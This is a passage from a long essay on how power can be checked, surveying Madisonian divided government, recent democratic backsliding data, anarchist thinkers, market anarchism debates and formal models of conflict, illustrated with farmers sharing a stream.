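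Kavka's angels already cast doubt on the first half of the argument. The second half rests on the assumption that acting well in politics takes as much virtue as acting well in private. Often it takes less. Suppose a million drivers would each have to pay $2,000 extra for a clean car, and each would get health benefits worth $5,000 if they all switched. A driver gets only half a cent of that benefit from his own switch, so a selfish driver won't buy the car. A law requiring everyone to switch would leave him $3,000 better off, but his vote is worth less than a cent to him if it has a one in a million chance of deciding the matter. Freiman is right that a purely selfish driver will neither buy the car nor make the effort to vote for the law. But a driver willing to sacrifice $50 to do the right thing might spend an evening reading about the candidates, even though he wouldn't pay $2,000 extra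 for the car. Unfortunately, voting on a prejudice also takes little sacrifice.

Defenders of divided power can add that Freiman treats the people who run the state as though they all wanted the same thing. Madison did not expect officials to be just, but a senator who would gladly take a bribe may still expose a rival for taking one. Such rivalry can stop officials from doing things, but it can't make them do something none of them wants, and it doesn't work if the same rich family pays them all.

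Freiman says we should judge the private sector as we judge a baseball player, against the available alternatives rather than perfection. His example is Bryce Harper, who fails in two-thirds of his attempts to get a hit, but whose team would be foolish to drop him for someone worse. We should judge the state the same way, because showing that unjust people will run it badly doesn't show that they would behave better without it.

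### Do strong citizens make a weak state?

Hobbes assumed that any power the subjects kept would weaken the sovereign. Acemoglu and Robinson (2023), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive*, offer a model in which this need not happen. Elites build up the state's capacity, partly because it is productive and partly because it helps them control everyone else. The rest of society can respond by building its own capacity for collective action. As in other contests, each side has most reason to invest when the two are closely matched, because extra effort by either makes little difference when one is far ahead.

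The result depends on the initial balance of power between society and the elite. If society is much stronger, the state stays weak. Among the Tiv of precolonial Nigeria, social norms prevented a state from forming at all. If the elite is much stronger, the state becomes despotic. If they begin fairly evenly matched, each has to keep strengthening itself to keep up with the other, which produces what Acemoglu and Robinson call an inclusive state. They place ancient Athens and early modern England on this path, which gave their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor* its title. An earlier version of the paper, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, reports that states in continuing competition with society develop more capacity than weak or despotic ones.

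The farmers might see the same effect on a small scale. They would hide water from a magistrate they could not control, but might pay for a bigger sluice and more bailiffs if they could dismiss him. Still, Acemoglu and Robinson's conclusion depends on assumptions about how the two sides invest, and a few historical examples can only illustrate it. Under their model, a country that starts outside the corridor also has little reason for hope.

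### How governments are escaping their limits

V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of scholars and other experts to rate how countries are governed in practice. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that legislatures had substantially less control over the executive in 21 countries in 2025 than in 2015, and more in only four. The rule of law had weakened in 22 countries and improved in seven.

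Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The table lists some of the ways conditions had worsened since each country's decline began.

| Change | Countries, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| More government censorship of the media | 32 |
| More repression of civil society groups | 30 |
| Less independent election authorities | 25 |
| Fewer legislative investigations of government wrongdoing | 20 |
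| Weaker legislative oversight of the executive | 19 |

Nord and colleagues add that freedom of expression is often lost first. This makes sense if Weingast is right. Citizens can't resist together unless they hear about an abuse and know that others object to it, and censorship interferes with both.

Several of these governments have overcome Madison's checks by winning control of more than one branch. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party controlled the legislature, which replaced the Supreme Court's judges. Bukele then won a second term in 2024 despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. In Mexico, the governing party held the presidency and a legislative majority and introduced judicial elections, which Nord and colleagues say have politicised the courts. Kuwait's Emir instead suspended the National Assembly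 indefinitely in 2024.

The United States, where Madison's design has operated longest, lost a third of its score for legislative constraints in 2025, and the score is now at its lowest level in over a century. Its elections remained largely unaffected. In Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, Plescia, a researcher at the University of Vienna, explains that leaders can keep institutions formally in place while weakening them from the inside. She says that Congress now tries less often to investigate unconstitutional and illegal acts by the president.

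The legislature can be the aggressor instead of the executive. Peru has had seven presidents since its decline began in 2021, and voters had elected only one of them to the post. Some scholars blame an overbearing legislature, which is closer to what Madison feared.

These ratings are expert judgements, and V-Dem revises them every year. Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. Nord and colleagues infer that a democracy in decline is more likely to break down than to survive, but the 28 exclude countries whose decline has already ended. Some of those countries recovered, such as Brazil and Poland, and others did not, such as Türkiye, so the true survival rate could be higher or lower.

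South Korea's decline ended in 2023, but in December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within hours, Assembly members, including some from his own party, got into the building and voted to lift martial law while a crowd protested outside. The soldiers withdrew after the vote, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

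## How do anarchists propose to balance power without a ruler?

President Bukele and President Yoon pushed against the limits on their power. The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin thought that even rulers with no such ambition would end up dominating people. In *Power Corrupts the Best* (1867), he imagined a state under the most favorable conditions, in which citizens freely agree to set it up and elect only the most intelligent, brave and devoted among them to govern.

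At first these rulers live like everyone else and have no privileges apart from their duties. But people with such gifts are rare, so voters who want good rulers must keep choosing from the same few. A man in this position comes to think that by electing him, the people have admitted that they are his inferiors and can't govern themselves. Since they need him and he doesn't need them, he concludes that they ought to obey him for their own safety. He comes to despise the masses and overrate himself. Bakunin believed this would happen to even the best men, because "nothing is more dangerous for man's private morality than the habit of command".

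Madison and Weingast worried about officials who take other people's money or violate their rights. Bakunin describes a ruler who may not want to do either, but who sincerely believes that people are better off under him. His concern for their welfare therefore gives him a moral reason to keep power. This is a serious objection to the hope that electing virtuous people will make government safe.

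Bakunin overstated his case when he wrote that power spoils people "infallibly and always". In Bendahan's experiments, leaders with more power behaved worse on average, which doesn't show that power spoils everyone. Bakunin's argument also depends on the same few people continuing to win office. If the farmers in a valley drew lots each year for the job of water magistrate, nobody would get used to commanding. Bakunin assumed that too few people were fit to rule, but an anarchist who thinks ordinary people can run their own affairs can hardly believe that, so perhaps he granted it only for the sake of argument. Habits of command can also develop outside governments. Bakunin himself planned secret revolutionary societies, which he described in a letter as an invisible dictatorship.

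### Proudhon's balance of forces

Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, a French printer who called himself an anarchist as early as 1840, wanted people to restrain one another directly. He did not expect their interests to harmonise naturally, and he thought communism would crush individuals. He defined justice as a respect for human dignity that people feel spontaneously and guarantee to one another, according to Harbold's *Justice in the Thought of Pierre-Joseph Proudhon* (1969). Harbold considers the mutual guarantee the crucial part. When two people respect each other's interests, their forces balance and neither has to submit.

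Proudhon defended a right of force. In the extracts published as *Proudhon on Force and Rights (War and Peace)*, he argued that strength is a human faculty and deserves its due, as labour and intelligence do. In a fable he discussed, a lion hunts with a cow, a goat and a hind, then claims the whole catch. Proudhon thought the lion was entitled to a larger share for its strength, but had cheated by counting the same strength several times under different names. He expected people to replace fighting with mutual guarantees, so that rights based on force would gradually give way to rights based on labour, free thought and finally liberty.

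Proudhon's practical proposals were federation and mutual exchange. In *The Principle of Federation* (1863), he proposed that towns and provinces make contracts with one another for limited purposes, each keeping more power than it gave up. Workers would exchange goods at prices that reflected their labour and borrow cheaply from a bank set up for their benefit. He founded such a bank in 1849 but closed it within months, after a court sentenced him to prison for attacking the president in print.

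Proudhon held that people's income should equal what they produce. If all eight people in the two farm households worked equally on the dam, the six downstream would earn 45 of the 60 it adds and the two upstream would earn 15. If the upstream farmer also kept the 40 he already had, upstream would have 55 and downstream 45. Proudhon might not have let him keep it, since in 1846 he asked how anyone could justify a privilege to wealth that does not come from work.

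If justice is a balance of forces, though, weaker people may deserve less. In *On Justice* (1858), Proudhon rated men and women at 3 to 2 for each of physical strength, intellect and moral strength. He multiplied these ratios to get 27 to 8 and concluded that women should be subordinate. Equal respect for human dignity should have ruled this out, but Proudhon did not apply it to women. His theory of politics also required much equality at the start. He argued that a country with universal suffrage could ward off despotism only if the masses had equal education and fortune, and he needed some way to achieve that equality without a government.

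### Could egoists manage without a shared morality?

The German philosopher Max Stirner thought people should get rid of morality along with the state. In *The Ego and Its Own* (1844), he argued that a person who stops obeying the king and starts obeying Duty or Humanity has only changed masters. He proposed unions of egoists, which people would join because they were useful and leave when they were not. Property would belong to whoever could take and hold it.

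Stirner's farmers could still build a dam. Gauthier wanted the upstream farmer to become someone who keeps his word, but Stirner would let him draw extra water whenever he could get away with it. His neighbour would have to rely on a second lock on the sluice, or on friends, for protection. Stirner expected the poor to benefit from this, because workers who realised how strong they were together could take what they wanted. Someone like Sesha, who can't take anything, would depend on people who enjoyed looking after her. Stirner said he loved people too, but for the happiness it gave him rather than out of duty.

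William Godwin took almost the opposite view in his *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). He argued that if the archbishop and philosopher Fénelon and his chambermaid were trapped in a burning building and I could save only one, I should save Fénelon, who would do more good for mankind, even if the chambermaid were my mother. Godwin gave everyone the same agent-neutral aim, so his citizens would avoid the dilemma Ana and Ben faced. He expected governments to become unnecessary as people learned to reason about the general good. People would live in small parishes, where juries would eventually give advice instead of orders, and neighbours would correct one another by frank criticism.

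Frank criticism from all one's neighbours could be oppressive. George Orwell objected in 1946 that public opinion, the only restraint in a society without law, is less tolerant than any legal system. A legal system at least leaves people alone if they obey the law. Godwin thought that sincere people would respect each other's private judgement, but this is harder when one thinks a neighbour's judgement is harming mankind.

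In *Mutual Aid* (1902), the Russian geographer Peter Kropotkin based anarchism on feelings that people already have. He argued that natural selection often favours animals that help each other, and described cooperation in villages, medieval guilds and lifeboat crews. He wrote that a man who runs to a burning house with a bucket is moved by a sense of human solidarity broader than love for the owner, whom he may never have met. Kropotkin thought this sense could hold society together and that states had weakened it by taking over the work of local associations.

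Kropotkin admitted that tribal peoples often followed one standard among themselves and another towards outsiders. This fits the ethnographies that Curry and colleagues studied, in which helping one's own group was widely approved. He expected the circle of solidarity to keep widening, but his examples are stronger evidence that people cooperate without rulers than that they do so impartially.

Anarchists are on both sides of the dispute about shared morality. Godwin thought people could do without rulers because they could all learn to care about the general good. Kropotkin thought they could because they already felt some solidarity. Stirner thought self-interest and the power to resist were enough. Proudhon wanted both a balance of power and a conscience, and never quite settled which should prevail when they conflicted.

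### A constitution without a sovereign

Pettit says that law and a well-designed state can protect people from domination. In *Anarchism and non-domination* (2019), Ruth Kinna and Alex Prichard argue that anarchists used the same ideal of freedom from domination to reject both the state and private property. They quote Tolstoy's example of a master who could order his slave John to clean out the cesspool. After abolition he can't order John to do it, but he has money and can choose among hundreds of poor men who want the job. Proudhon had made a similar point about freed slaves and serfs who received no land and had to become tenants of the people who owned it.

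Many republicans would respond with higher taxes on the rich or a basic income for everyone. Kinna and Prichard reply that as long as a constitution protects exclusive ownership, such measures only change who dominates whom. This seems too hasty. If John had enough income to refuse the cesspool, his position would improve a great deal, and taxing his former master to pay for it would not obviously put the master in John's power. They have a better reply to Pettit's argument that without a state, wealth would accumulate in fewer and fewer hands. They answer that it accumulates because of a kind of property that the state enforces, so removing both might remove the problem.

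Anarchists can accept constitutions. Albert Parsons, whom the state of Illinois hanged in 1887 after the Haymarket bombing, called himself both an anarchist and a constitutionalist. Kinna and Prichard think that people who are given power also need rules about how they may use it. In a later study with Thomas Swann, they found that the Occupy protest camps in New York, Oakland and London had declarations of principle, specialised working groups, voting procedures and rules of conduct. The campers designed these partly to stop anyone from dominating the rest.

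Unlike a republican constitution, an anarchist agreement gives nobody final authority. Republican farmers would record who owned the water, appoint a magistrate and let either farmer challenge him in court. Anarchist farmers might agree that nobody owns the stream and that each household can take what it uses. They would send delegates to a valley assembly and could recall them, or leave the agreement, at any time.

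The freedom to leave protects a household from the assembly, but it also lets an upstream farmer walk out and fence off the stream. The others must then either accept this or stop him. Kinna and Prichard report that nineteenth-century anarchists agreed with republicans that law needs force behind it, and objected only to one body monopolizing that force. An anarchist constitution therefore depends on enough people being willing to defend it and agreeing on when somebody has broken it.

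### Buying protection

Market anarchists would abolish the state but keep private property. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1995), the economist David Friedman defines a government as an agency of coercion that most people accept as legitimate, even when it does things they would call robbery or kidnapping if a private person did them. He proposes replacing it with private agencies that sell protection and private courts that settle disputes.

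Suppose Friedman comes home to find his television missing. A camera shows that Joe Bock took it. Friedman's agency, Tannahelp, tells Joe that six large employees will collect it in the morning. Joe replies that his own agency, Dawn Defense, will stop them. But a fight would be expensive for both firms, because they would have to pay their employees more for the risk. They would then have to charge their customers more and would lose business to a competitor. So they let an arbitrator decide whether Joe is guilty, and if he is, Dawn Defense does not defend him. Established agencies would agree on a court in advance.

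The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a similar system in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013). He imagines a man who locks up local vandals in his basement and then demands that his neighbours pay him for the service, threatening to lock them up too if they refuse. Most of us would think he had no right to do this, and Huemer asks what gives a government the right to do the same. Like Friedman, he expects competing agencies to avoid war because it is expensive. He adds that most people morally object to unprovoked violence, so an aggressive agency would have trouble finding customers and staff.

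Friedman expects agencies to bargain over laws as well. In his example, one agency's customers would pay $20,000 a year in total to have cases go to a court that uses the death penalty, and another's would pay $40,000 to avoid it. The second agency pays the first agency $30,000 to accept a court without the death penalty. It then charges its own customers $35,000 more, while the first agency cuts its fees by $25,000. Each agency makes an extra $5,000, and both sets of customers are better off than without the deal.

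This is a clever way to settle a moral disagreement, but whoever will pay more gets the law they want. A household with an income of $5,000 a year can't bid more than that for a right to water, however badly it needs the water. Friedman's partial answer is that a poor man who needs flour for bread will outbid a man twice as rich who has already bought his bread and wants more flour to make Halloween masks. But the upstream farmer may want the water for a profitable orchard, and could then still outbid the household. In *My Response to David Osterfeld*, Friedman concedes that a market for law need not produce libertarian law. He argues that it would tend to produce efficient law, and that efficient law would usually protect freedom.

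He makes a similar argument about criminals. Victims should be willing to spend more on protection than thieves would spend on stealing, because stolen goods are usually worth less to the thief than to the owner. An agency for thieves would therefore lose a war against the other agencies. This assumes that victims can pay and that thieves are a minority, so the argument is weaker for a poor minority whom everybody else wants to rob.

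### Would one agency take over?

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, argued that Friedman's kind of market would turn into a state even if nobody intended it. He reasoned that the second-strongest protection agency may be useless in a dispute with a customer of the strongest, whereas the second-best car is still a good car. If two agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's customers will switch to the winner. If each wins near its own headquarters, people will join whichever is stronger where they live. If they are evenly matched and fight often, they will eventually agree to let a common court settle their disputes. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system.

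The dominant agency then forbids outsiders to punish its customers by methods it considers unreliable. Others may claim the same right, but only the dominant agency can enforce its judgment. Nozick thought it should compensate outsiders for this restriction by protecting them too, which would turn it into a minimal state without violating anyone's rights. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, reprinted by Mises Daily, the market anarchist Murray Rothbard objected that no actual state had come about in this way.

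*Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia* makes the more technical objection that Nozick assumed territorial boundaries without explaining how the process would produce them. His argument also depends on agencies fighting, or at least on customers expecting them to. If Friedman is right that war is bad for business, most disputes will go straight to arbitration, and a strong agency will have little advantage over a weak one. Nozick's remaining claim is that agencies with a common court already form a single system. Friedman can accept the court and deny that it is a government, because by his definition an agency that claims no rights other people lack is not a government. But the downstream farmer still doesn't know whether anyone can resist the court when it is wrong.

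Friedman thought the number of agencies mattered more. Three might conspire to rule the United States, he wrote, but if there were 10,000, customers would hire another agency to protect them from the conspirators. He guessed that the number would be nearer 10,000, because police forces serving a million people seemed too large to be efficient.

However, Friedman's plan requires each pair of agencies to agree on which court to use, so 10,000 agencies would need about 50 million agreements. Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, reasonably answers that most crime is local, so a firm in Los Angeles would rarely have to deal with one in Boston. If Los Angeles had 20 firms, they would need only 190 agreements among themselves. That number is manageable, but so few firms could also collude more easily.

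### If agencies can cooperate, can they collude?

In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that private protection agencies could join together and become a government. He describes protection as a network industry, in which a firm can succeed only if it gets along with its competitors. Shoppers don't care whether one supermarket is in a price war with another, but nobody wants a protection agency whose decisions the others ignore. The agencies must also be able to suppress an outlaw firm that promises never to hand over guilty customers. Cowen argues that if they can do this, they can also suppress an honest newcomer with lower prices, divide up the territory and start collecting taxes. Agencies too disorganised to stop the newcomer would also fail to stop the outlaw. Having a large number of agencies wouldn't solve the problem,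 because they would become small governments.

Bryan Caplan replied that the two boycotts are different. People avoid doing business with a thief or a killer to protect themselves, so no one has to make them. But an agency that refuses to deal with an honest newcomer gives up something useful to help the whole industry, and each agency would prefer that the others make that sacrifice. He also pointed out that an industry may have several networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, and that networks differ in how much they can demand. A protection agency that lost access to the common courts could still patrol streets and guard buildings.

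In *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003), Caplan and Edward Stringham developed this into a distinction between self-enforcing cooperation and other cooperation. They argue that arbitration is self-enforcing because each agency has its own reason to take part, while a cartel has to stop its members from cheating. In 1858, many New England banks refused to put up with the rules of a clearing system run by the Suffolk Bank and left it for a new rival.

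Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, but think arbitration already takes quite a lot. They model a dispute as a game between two agencies, Able and Baker, who can each challenge or back down. Suppose the dispute is worth $600 and a fight costs each side $2,000. Able's payoff is listed first.

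| | Baker backs down | Baker challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Able backs down | 300, 300 | 0, 600 |
| Able challenges | 600, 0 | −2,000, −2,000 |

Each agency wants to challenge if the other will back down, and to back down if the other will challenge. An arbitrator can solve this by announcing whose turn it is to give way. Once each expects the other to obey, neither gains by disobeying, so Caplan and Stringham are right that arbitration can be self-enforcing. But an arrangement in which Baker always gives way, whatever the evidence, is self-enforcing too. If Able wins half its cases under arbitration, it averages $300 a case. If it instead fights once and frightens Baker into always giving way, it loses $2,000 plus the $300 it could have expected from that case, but gains an extra $300 on average in each later case. It recovers its loss after eight later cases. An agreement to arbitrate is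 therefore safer when neither agency believes that one fight would make the other give way for good.

Cowen and Sutter then suppose that the established agencies refuse to arbitrate with a new firm called Young Guns. Able might prefer to make a private deal with it, but the network can threaten to expel Able and can stop hiring any arbitrator who helps. This resembles the strict boycott that Koons proposed for fair-minded people, except that its purpose is to keep out a competitor. Able also has its own reason to stand firm, since customers may leave an agency that backs down. The network could also use the threat of expulsion to change members' laws. If most agencies banned drugs, for example, they could threaten to expel one that did not.

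Expulsion is a greater threat to an agency when fighting is more expensive. With about 260 million Americans in the mid-1990s, 10,000 agencies would have had about 26,000 customers each. Suppose one customer in a hundred has a dispute each year, and an expelled agency has to fight over each one. At $2,000 a fight, this costs $20 per customer a year, and the agency might survive. At $50,000 a fight, it costs $500, and the agency probably would not. Friedman needs fighting to be expensive, because otherwise agencies have less reason to go to court, but that expense also gives a network more power over anyone it shuts out. Caplan can reply that the network's members must also pay for these fights, so each would be tempted to make peace with the expelled agency. The boycott would then depend on how easily the other members can catch and punish one that does.

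Cowen and Sutter's best historical parallel is the National Collegiate Athletic Association. American colleges formed it in the early twentieth century to make football less violent, and in 1952 it adopted measures to punish colleges that paid their players. Caplan's example of a weak network is the American Economic Association, which has never managed to control the hiring of economists. Neither organisation has an army, so the comparison is weak evidence of how armed firms would behave. Cowen and Sutter also point out that governments exist all over the world, which suggests that people easily cooperate to coerce others. This is a reason to doubt that anarchy would last, but many states began with conquest, so their existence doesn't show that protection firms would merge into one.

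Caplan was willing to rely partly on people's beliefs to limit power. Cowen had complained that it was too convenient to invoke libertarian ideology to stop a cartel, but Caplan replied that governments depend on ideology too. Friedman had already made a similar point about soldiers and police, who have the weapons to take over a country but usually don't. He thought the restraints on them were "essentially restraints interior to the men with guns". He added that businessmen would be less hungry for power than politicians, which Cowen doubted. But customers' beliefs can also undermine anarchy. *Law as a Regulated Private Good* observes that private legal systems could collude and become governments if enough of their customers wanted them to.

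## Does a balance of power last when nobody enforces it?

Friedman and Cowen disagreed about whether protection firms would stay separate, and Nozick expected one firm to become dominant. Economists have studied the same question more generally, using models of parties who have no ruler, customs or conscience and who can each spend effort on becoming stronger. These models leave out much of what restrains real people, so they are most useful for finding out what power alone can sustain.

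### When winning pays for more fighting

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when anarchy can last among parties who are free to seize and defend resources. His examples included gang warfare in Chicago under Prohibition, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. He thought anarchy could settle into a stable order only under certain conditions.

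In his model, each party divides its resources between producing things and fighting to gain or keep resources. When the two farms fight over land, the ratio of their shares equals the ratio of their fighting efforts raised to an exponent m, which measures how decisive fighting is. If one farm puts in twice as much effort as the other, it gets about 1.4 times as much land when m is 0.5, twice as much when m is 1, and four times as much when m is 2. Thick walls would tend to keep m low, because a somewhat stronger attacker still gains little.

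A farm that gains land can afford more fighting. Let f1 and f2 be the fractions of their resources that the farms spend on fighting, and R1 and R2 the resources they hold. Their efforts are then f1R1 and f2R2, so when the shares stop changing,

R1/R2 = (f1R1/f2R2)^m, which simplifies to R1/R2 = (f1/f2)^(m/(1−m)).

Suppose the upstream farm spends 22 per cent of its resources on fighting, a tenth more than the downstream farm's 20 per cent. If m is 0.5, the upstream farm ends up with 1.1 times as much land as the downstream farm. If m is 0.9, the exponent is 9 and it ends up with about 2.4 times as much. If m is 1, the shares never settle. The upstream farm has 1.1 times as much land after the first round, 1.21 times as much after the second, and almost eleven times as much after 25.

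The downstream farmer could fight harder in reply, but this would use up more resources. If each unit of effort produces one unit of income, and each farmer chooses the best level of fighting given what the other does, both devote m/(2 − m) of their resources to fighting. The table shows what they have left.

| Decisiveness (m) | Land ratio if one farm spends a tenth more on fighting | Share each spends on fighting when both choose their best level | Income left to each farm |
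|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 33% | 33 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 82% | 9 |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | 90% | 5 |

Hirshleifer's second condition is that incomes must stay above the minimum people need to survive. If each household needs 16, two households with equal farms can survive when m is 0.75 but not when it is 0.9, even though the formula still gives a balance at 0.9. Each household's income also falls as the number of households grows. With m at 0.5 and the same land worth 100, two households would have 33 each, three would have 20 and four would have 14, which is too little to survive on.

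Hirshleifer expected that when anarchy breaks down, either a hierarchy or what he called "amorphy" would replace it. In amorphy, nobody holds territory and everyone consumes what they find, as fish do in the open sea.

His formula describes the shares the parties settle at, but not much about how they get there. It also treats each party as a single decision-maker, which fits a farmer better than a gang. *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken, 2006) models groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to the others, and reaches the opposite result, that the balance can survive even when m is above 1. A likely reason is that a group whose members shirk can't turn every gain into more fighting. Hausken still finds that high decisiveness makes the balance easier to upset and reduces the number of groups that can coexist. So the selfishness that stops citizens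 from uniting against a bad magistrate may also slow down a conqueror.

### Robbers who fear being next

Hirshleifer's parties fight alone, but those in *Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) can form coalitions. In a pillage game, any coalition can rob a weaker one at no cost and with no chance of failure. In the simplest version, wealth is the only source of power, so a coalition's strength equals its members' combined wealth.

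Suppose three farmers each own a third of the land. Any two can take the other's land, because together they have two-thirds. Each robber then owns half, so neither can rob the other, and their victim has no wealth left to tip the balance. An equal split is therefore stable between two farmers but not among three.

When four farmers each own a quarter of the land, one farmer's fear of being robbed later can protect another now. Suppose Ann and Bill want to rob Dora. If they succeed, they will be able to rob the fourth farmer, Carl, next. Carl can see this coming, so he does better to defend Dora, and two farmers with half the land can't rob two others with the other half. Carl would have the same reason to refuse if Ann and Bill invited him to join the robbery.

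Jordan's result depends on everybody having the same expectations about who will rob whom, because Carl will reliably defend Dora only if he knows that he would be the next victim. If Ann, Bill and Carl robbed Dora together and had no idea which of them would be next, each would have two chances in three of ending up with half the land. That averages a third of the land, more than the quarter each started with, so someone willing to gamble would join in.

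Unequal holdings can be stable for a similar reason. Suppose one farmer has half the land and two have a quarter each. The big farmer would like to rob one neighbour with the other's help, but any gain would leave him with more than half, and he could then rob his helper. So the two small farmers stand together, and their combined land equals his. *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan, 2001) describes an earlier game in which any coalition with more than half of all the wealth can take everything. The stable outcomes are those in which one player has half the wealth, or in which the number of players with equal shares is a power of two, such as two, four or eight.

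These balances depend on exact ties. If one of two farmers had 51 per cent of the land, he would take the other 49. Real robbery takes effort and sometimes fails, which would protect people from neighbours who are only slightly stronger. The game is more useful for explaining why a bystander might defend a victim he doesn't care about.

Whether a balance of power lasts also depends on where power comes from. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2015) models conflicts in which the larger side wins and wealth only breaks ties. With three players, the stable outcomes are those in which two split everything and the third gets nothing. With four or any larger even number, no stable set of outcomes treats all the players alike. So a society of four equals might be secure if power comes from land but insecure if it comes from numbers.

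Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, add a personal strength that nobody can steal, such as having grown sons. Suppose three farmers with strengths of 200, 200 and 140 contest land worth 100. If one of the strong farmers has no land and the other two farmers have 50 each, the weakest farmer's total power is only 190, so the landless farmer can rob him. If his strength were 160, his total power would be 210 and he could keep his half. No stable set exists for strengths of 200, 200 and 140. Kerber and colleagues find this in many three-player games, and find that stable outcomes leave every player with something only in special cases. A balance of power can therefore last a long time without protecting everyone under it.

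### Power passed down in families

Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models how power shifts over many generations. Each family inherits a stock of power, such as money for lobbying, useful friends or soldiers. The stock shrinks unless the family spends to maintain it, and adding to it quickly costs more per unit than adding to it slowly. In every generation the families compete for a prize worth 1. A family's chance of winning depends on the difference between its power and that of the others, so even a family with none has a small chance. Each family's power has an upper limit, and each generation cares only about its own gains.

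If a family's chance of winning is p, extra power raises that chance at the rate λp(1 − p), where λ measures how strongly power affects the outcome. This rate is highest when p is a half, as in an even fight with one rival, and low when the family is almost sure to win or lose. When N families are equally powerful, each has a chance of 1/N, so the rate is λ(N − 1)/N². Equality at the upper limit is stable only if this rate is greater than the cost of maintaining the last unit of power.

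The table shows the rate for λ = 4. Suppose maintaining the last unit costs 0.3.

| Equally powerful families | Each family's chance of winning | Gain from the last unit of power | Is it worth maintaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | Yes |
| 5 | 20% | 0.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.3% | 0.31 | Barely |
| 13 | 7.7% | 0.28 | No |
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 | No |

With thirteen or more families, each lets its power decline, and any family that gets ahead has more reason than the others to invest. Up to twelve families could still keep one another in check if they were so far ahead that the rest hardly affected the contest. Papazyan concludes that in large societies power falls into the hands of a few unless something outside the contest prevents it. The sociologist Robert Michels predicted this in 1911 and called it the iron law of oligarchy.

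This complicates Acemoglu and Robinson's more hopeful model, in which elites and the rest of society keep each other strong by competing. That model has only two sides. Papazyan gets the same result when a few closely matched parties compete, but competition among many parties discourages most of them.

The outcome also depends on where a society starts. Papazyan finds that three families can all reach the upper limit if they begin nearly level. If one begins far ahead, the other two give up and the leader becomes a dictator. If two begin well ahead of the third, they push each other upwards and leave the third behind.

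The conclusion about large societies is too strong in one respect. Papazyan's own conditions allow a second kind of equality, in which nobody has any power. It is stable if a family's first bit of power costs more than the family gains from it, and this gets easier to satisfy as the number of families grows. With a hundred families and λ = 4, a family gains only 0.04 per unit from its first bit of power, so nobody will start if the cost is 0.1. Oligarchies also need a starting cost, since otherwise the powerless would keep trying to gain power. So wherever a starting cost keeps oligarchs safe, it would also keep a society without power equal once there were enough families.

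But an unarmed society is vulnerable to anyone who gets a sudden head start. With the same numbers, a family that became about nine times as likely to win as any one of its neighbours would gain more from extra power than the 0.3 it takes to maintain. It would keep accumulating power, and none of the others would have a reason to try to catch up. People in this society would have to notice a rising family early and act together against it.

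Papazyan does not model coalitions, but says they might counteract the iron law. Armed equality can also survive in a large society if the prize grows fast enough with the population. It becomes the only stable outcome if people care enough about future generations, because reaching the upper limit requires only a temporary sacrifice, while the benefits continue.

Papazyan allows a player to represent a whole class, party or ethnic group, so a country of 50 million people with five well-organised blocs could behave like a society of five. Someone would still have to keep each bloc's leaders from dominating its members. Outside intervention might prevent oligarchy, but Papazyan points out that whoever intervenes becomes a player too.

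The model leaves out accidents, but Papazyan thinks a big enough shock could push a society from one pattern into another. *A Long Run Evolutionary Analysis of Group Conflict* studies a world where wars start very rarely and even the weakest group always has some chance of avoiding defeat. It gives conditions under which, over the long run, we would almost always see either a hegemony, in which one group dominates the rest, or a balance of power, though neither has to be permanent.

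### A promise that a rising neighbour can't make

If fighting is wasteful, two parties should be able to find a division that both prefer to a war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives three reasons why they sometimes fail. They may have private information about their strength and a reason to bluff, or they may be fighting over something they can't divide. The third reason is the commitment problem, in which they may fight because one of them can't be trusted to keep the deal later, even if both sides know all the facts and can divide everything.

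Suppose the downstream farmer has four sons who will be grown men next year. The stream is worth 100 a year for the next ten years. Either household can fight for sole control of it, and each side loses 100 in the fighting. The upstream farmer has a 70 per cent chance of winning now but only a 30 per cent chance from next year onwards.

If he fights now, he can expect 70 per cent of 1,000, minus the 100 he would lose by fighting, or 600. If he waits, his neighbour can give him at most the whole 100 this year. From next year she can offer him as little as he could get by fighting then, which is 30 per cent of the remaining 900, minus 100, or 170. Waiting brings him 270 in total, so he attacks while her sons are still boys.

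Both would have done better if she could have credibly promised him 65 a year for ten years. He would have had 650 instead of 600, and she would have had 350 instead of the 200 she could expect from an immediate fight (30 per cent of 1,000, less 100). But a year later she could have expected 530 from a fight and only 315 from nine more years of keeping her word. He knew this, so he wouldn't have believed her promise, even if she had been sincere when she made it.

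Robert Powell, another political scientist, emphasised in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large and rapid shifts in power cause this trouble. If the upstream farmer's chance were going to fall only from 70 per cent to 68, he could expect 512 from next year onwards. With this year's 100, he would have 612, so he would do better to wait. A slow decline leaves time to adjust the terms a little each year, but the same decline all at once may be more than any single year's payment can cover.

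She could try to make her promise believable by sending two of her sons to work in another valley, or by letting him hold the key to the sluice. Either would keep the peace by slowing the change in their relative power. They could also write the terms down, but the terms, like constitutional checks, would help only if somebody was willing and able to enforce them.

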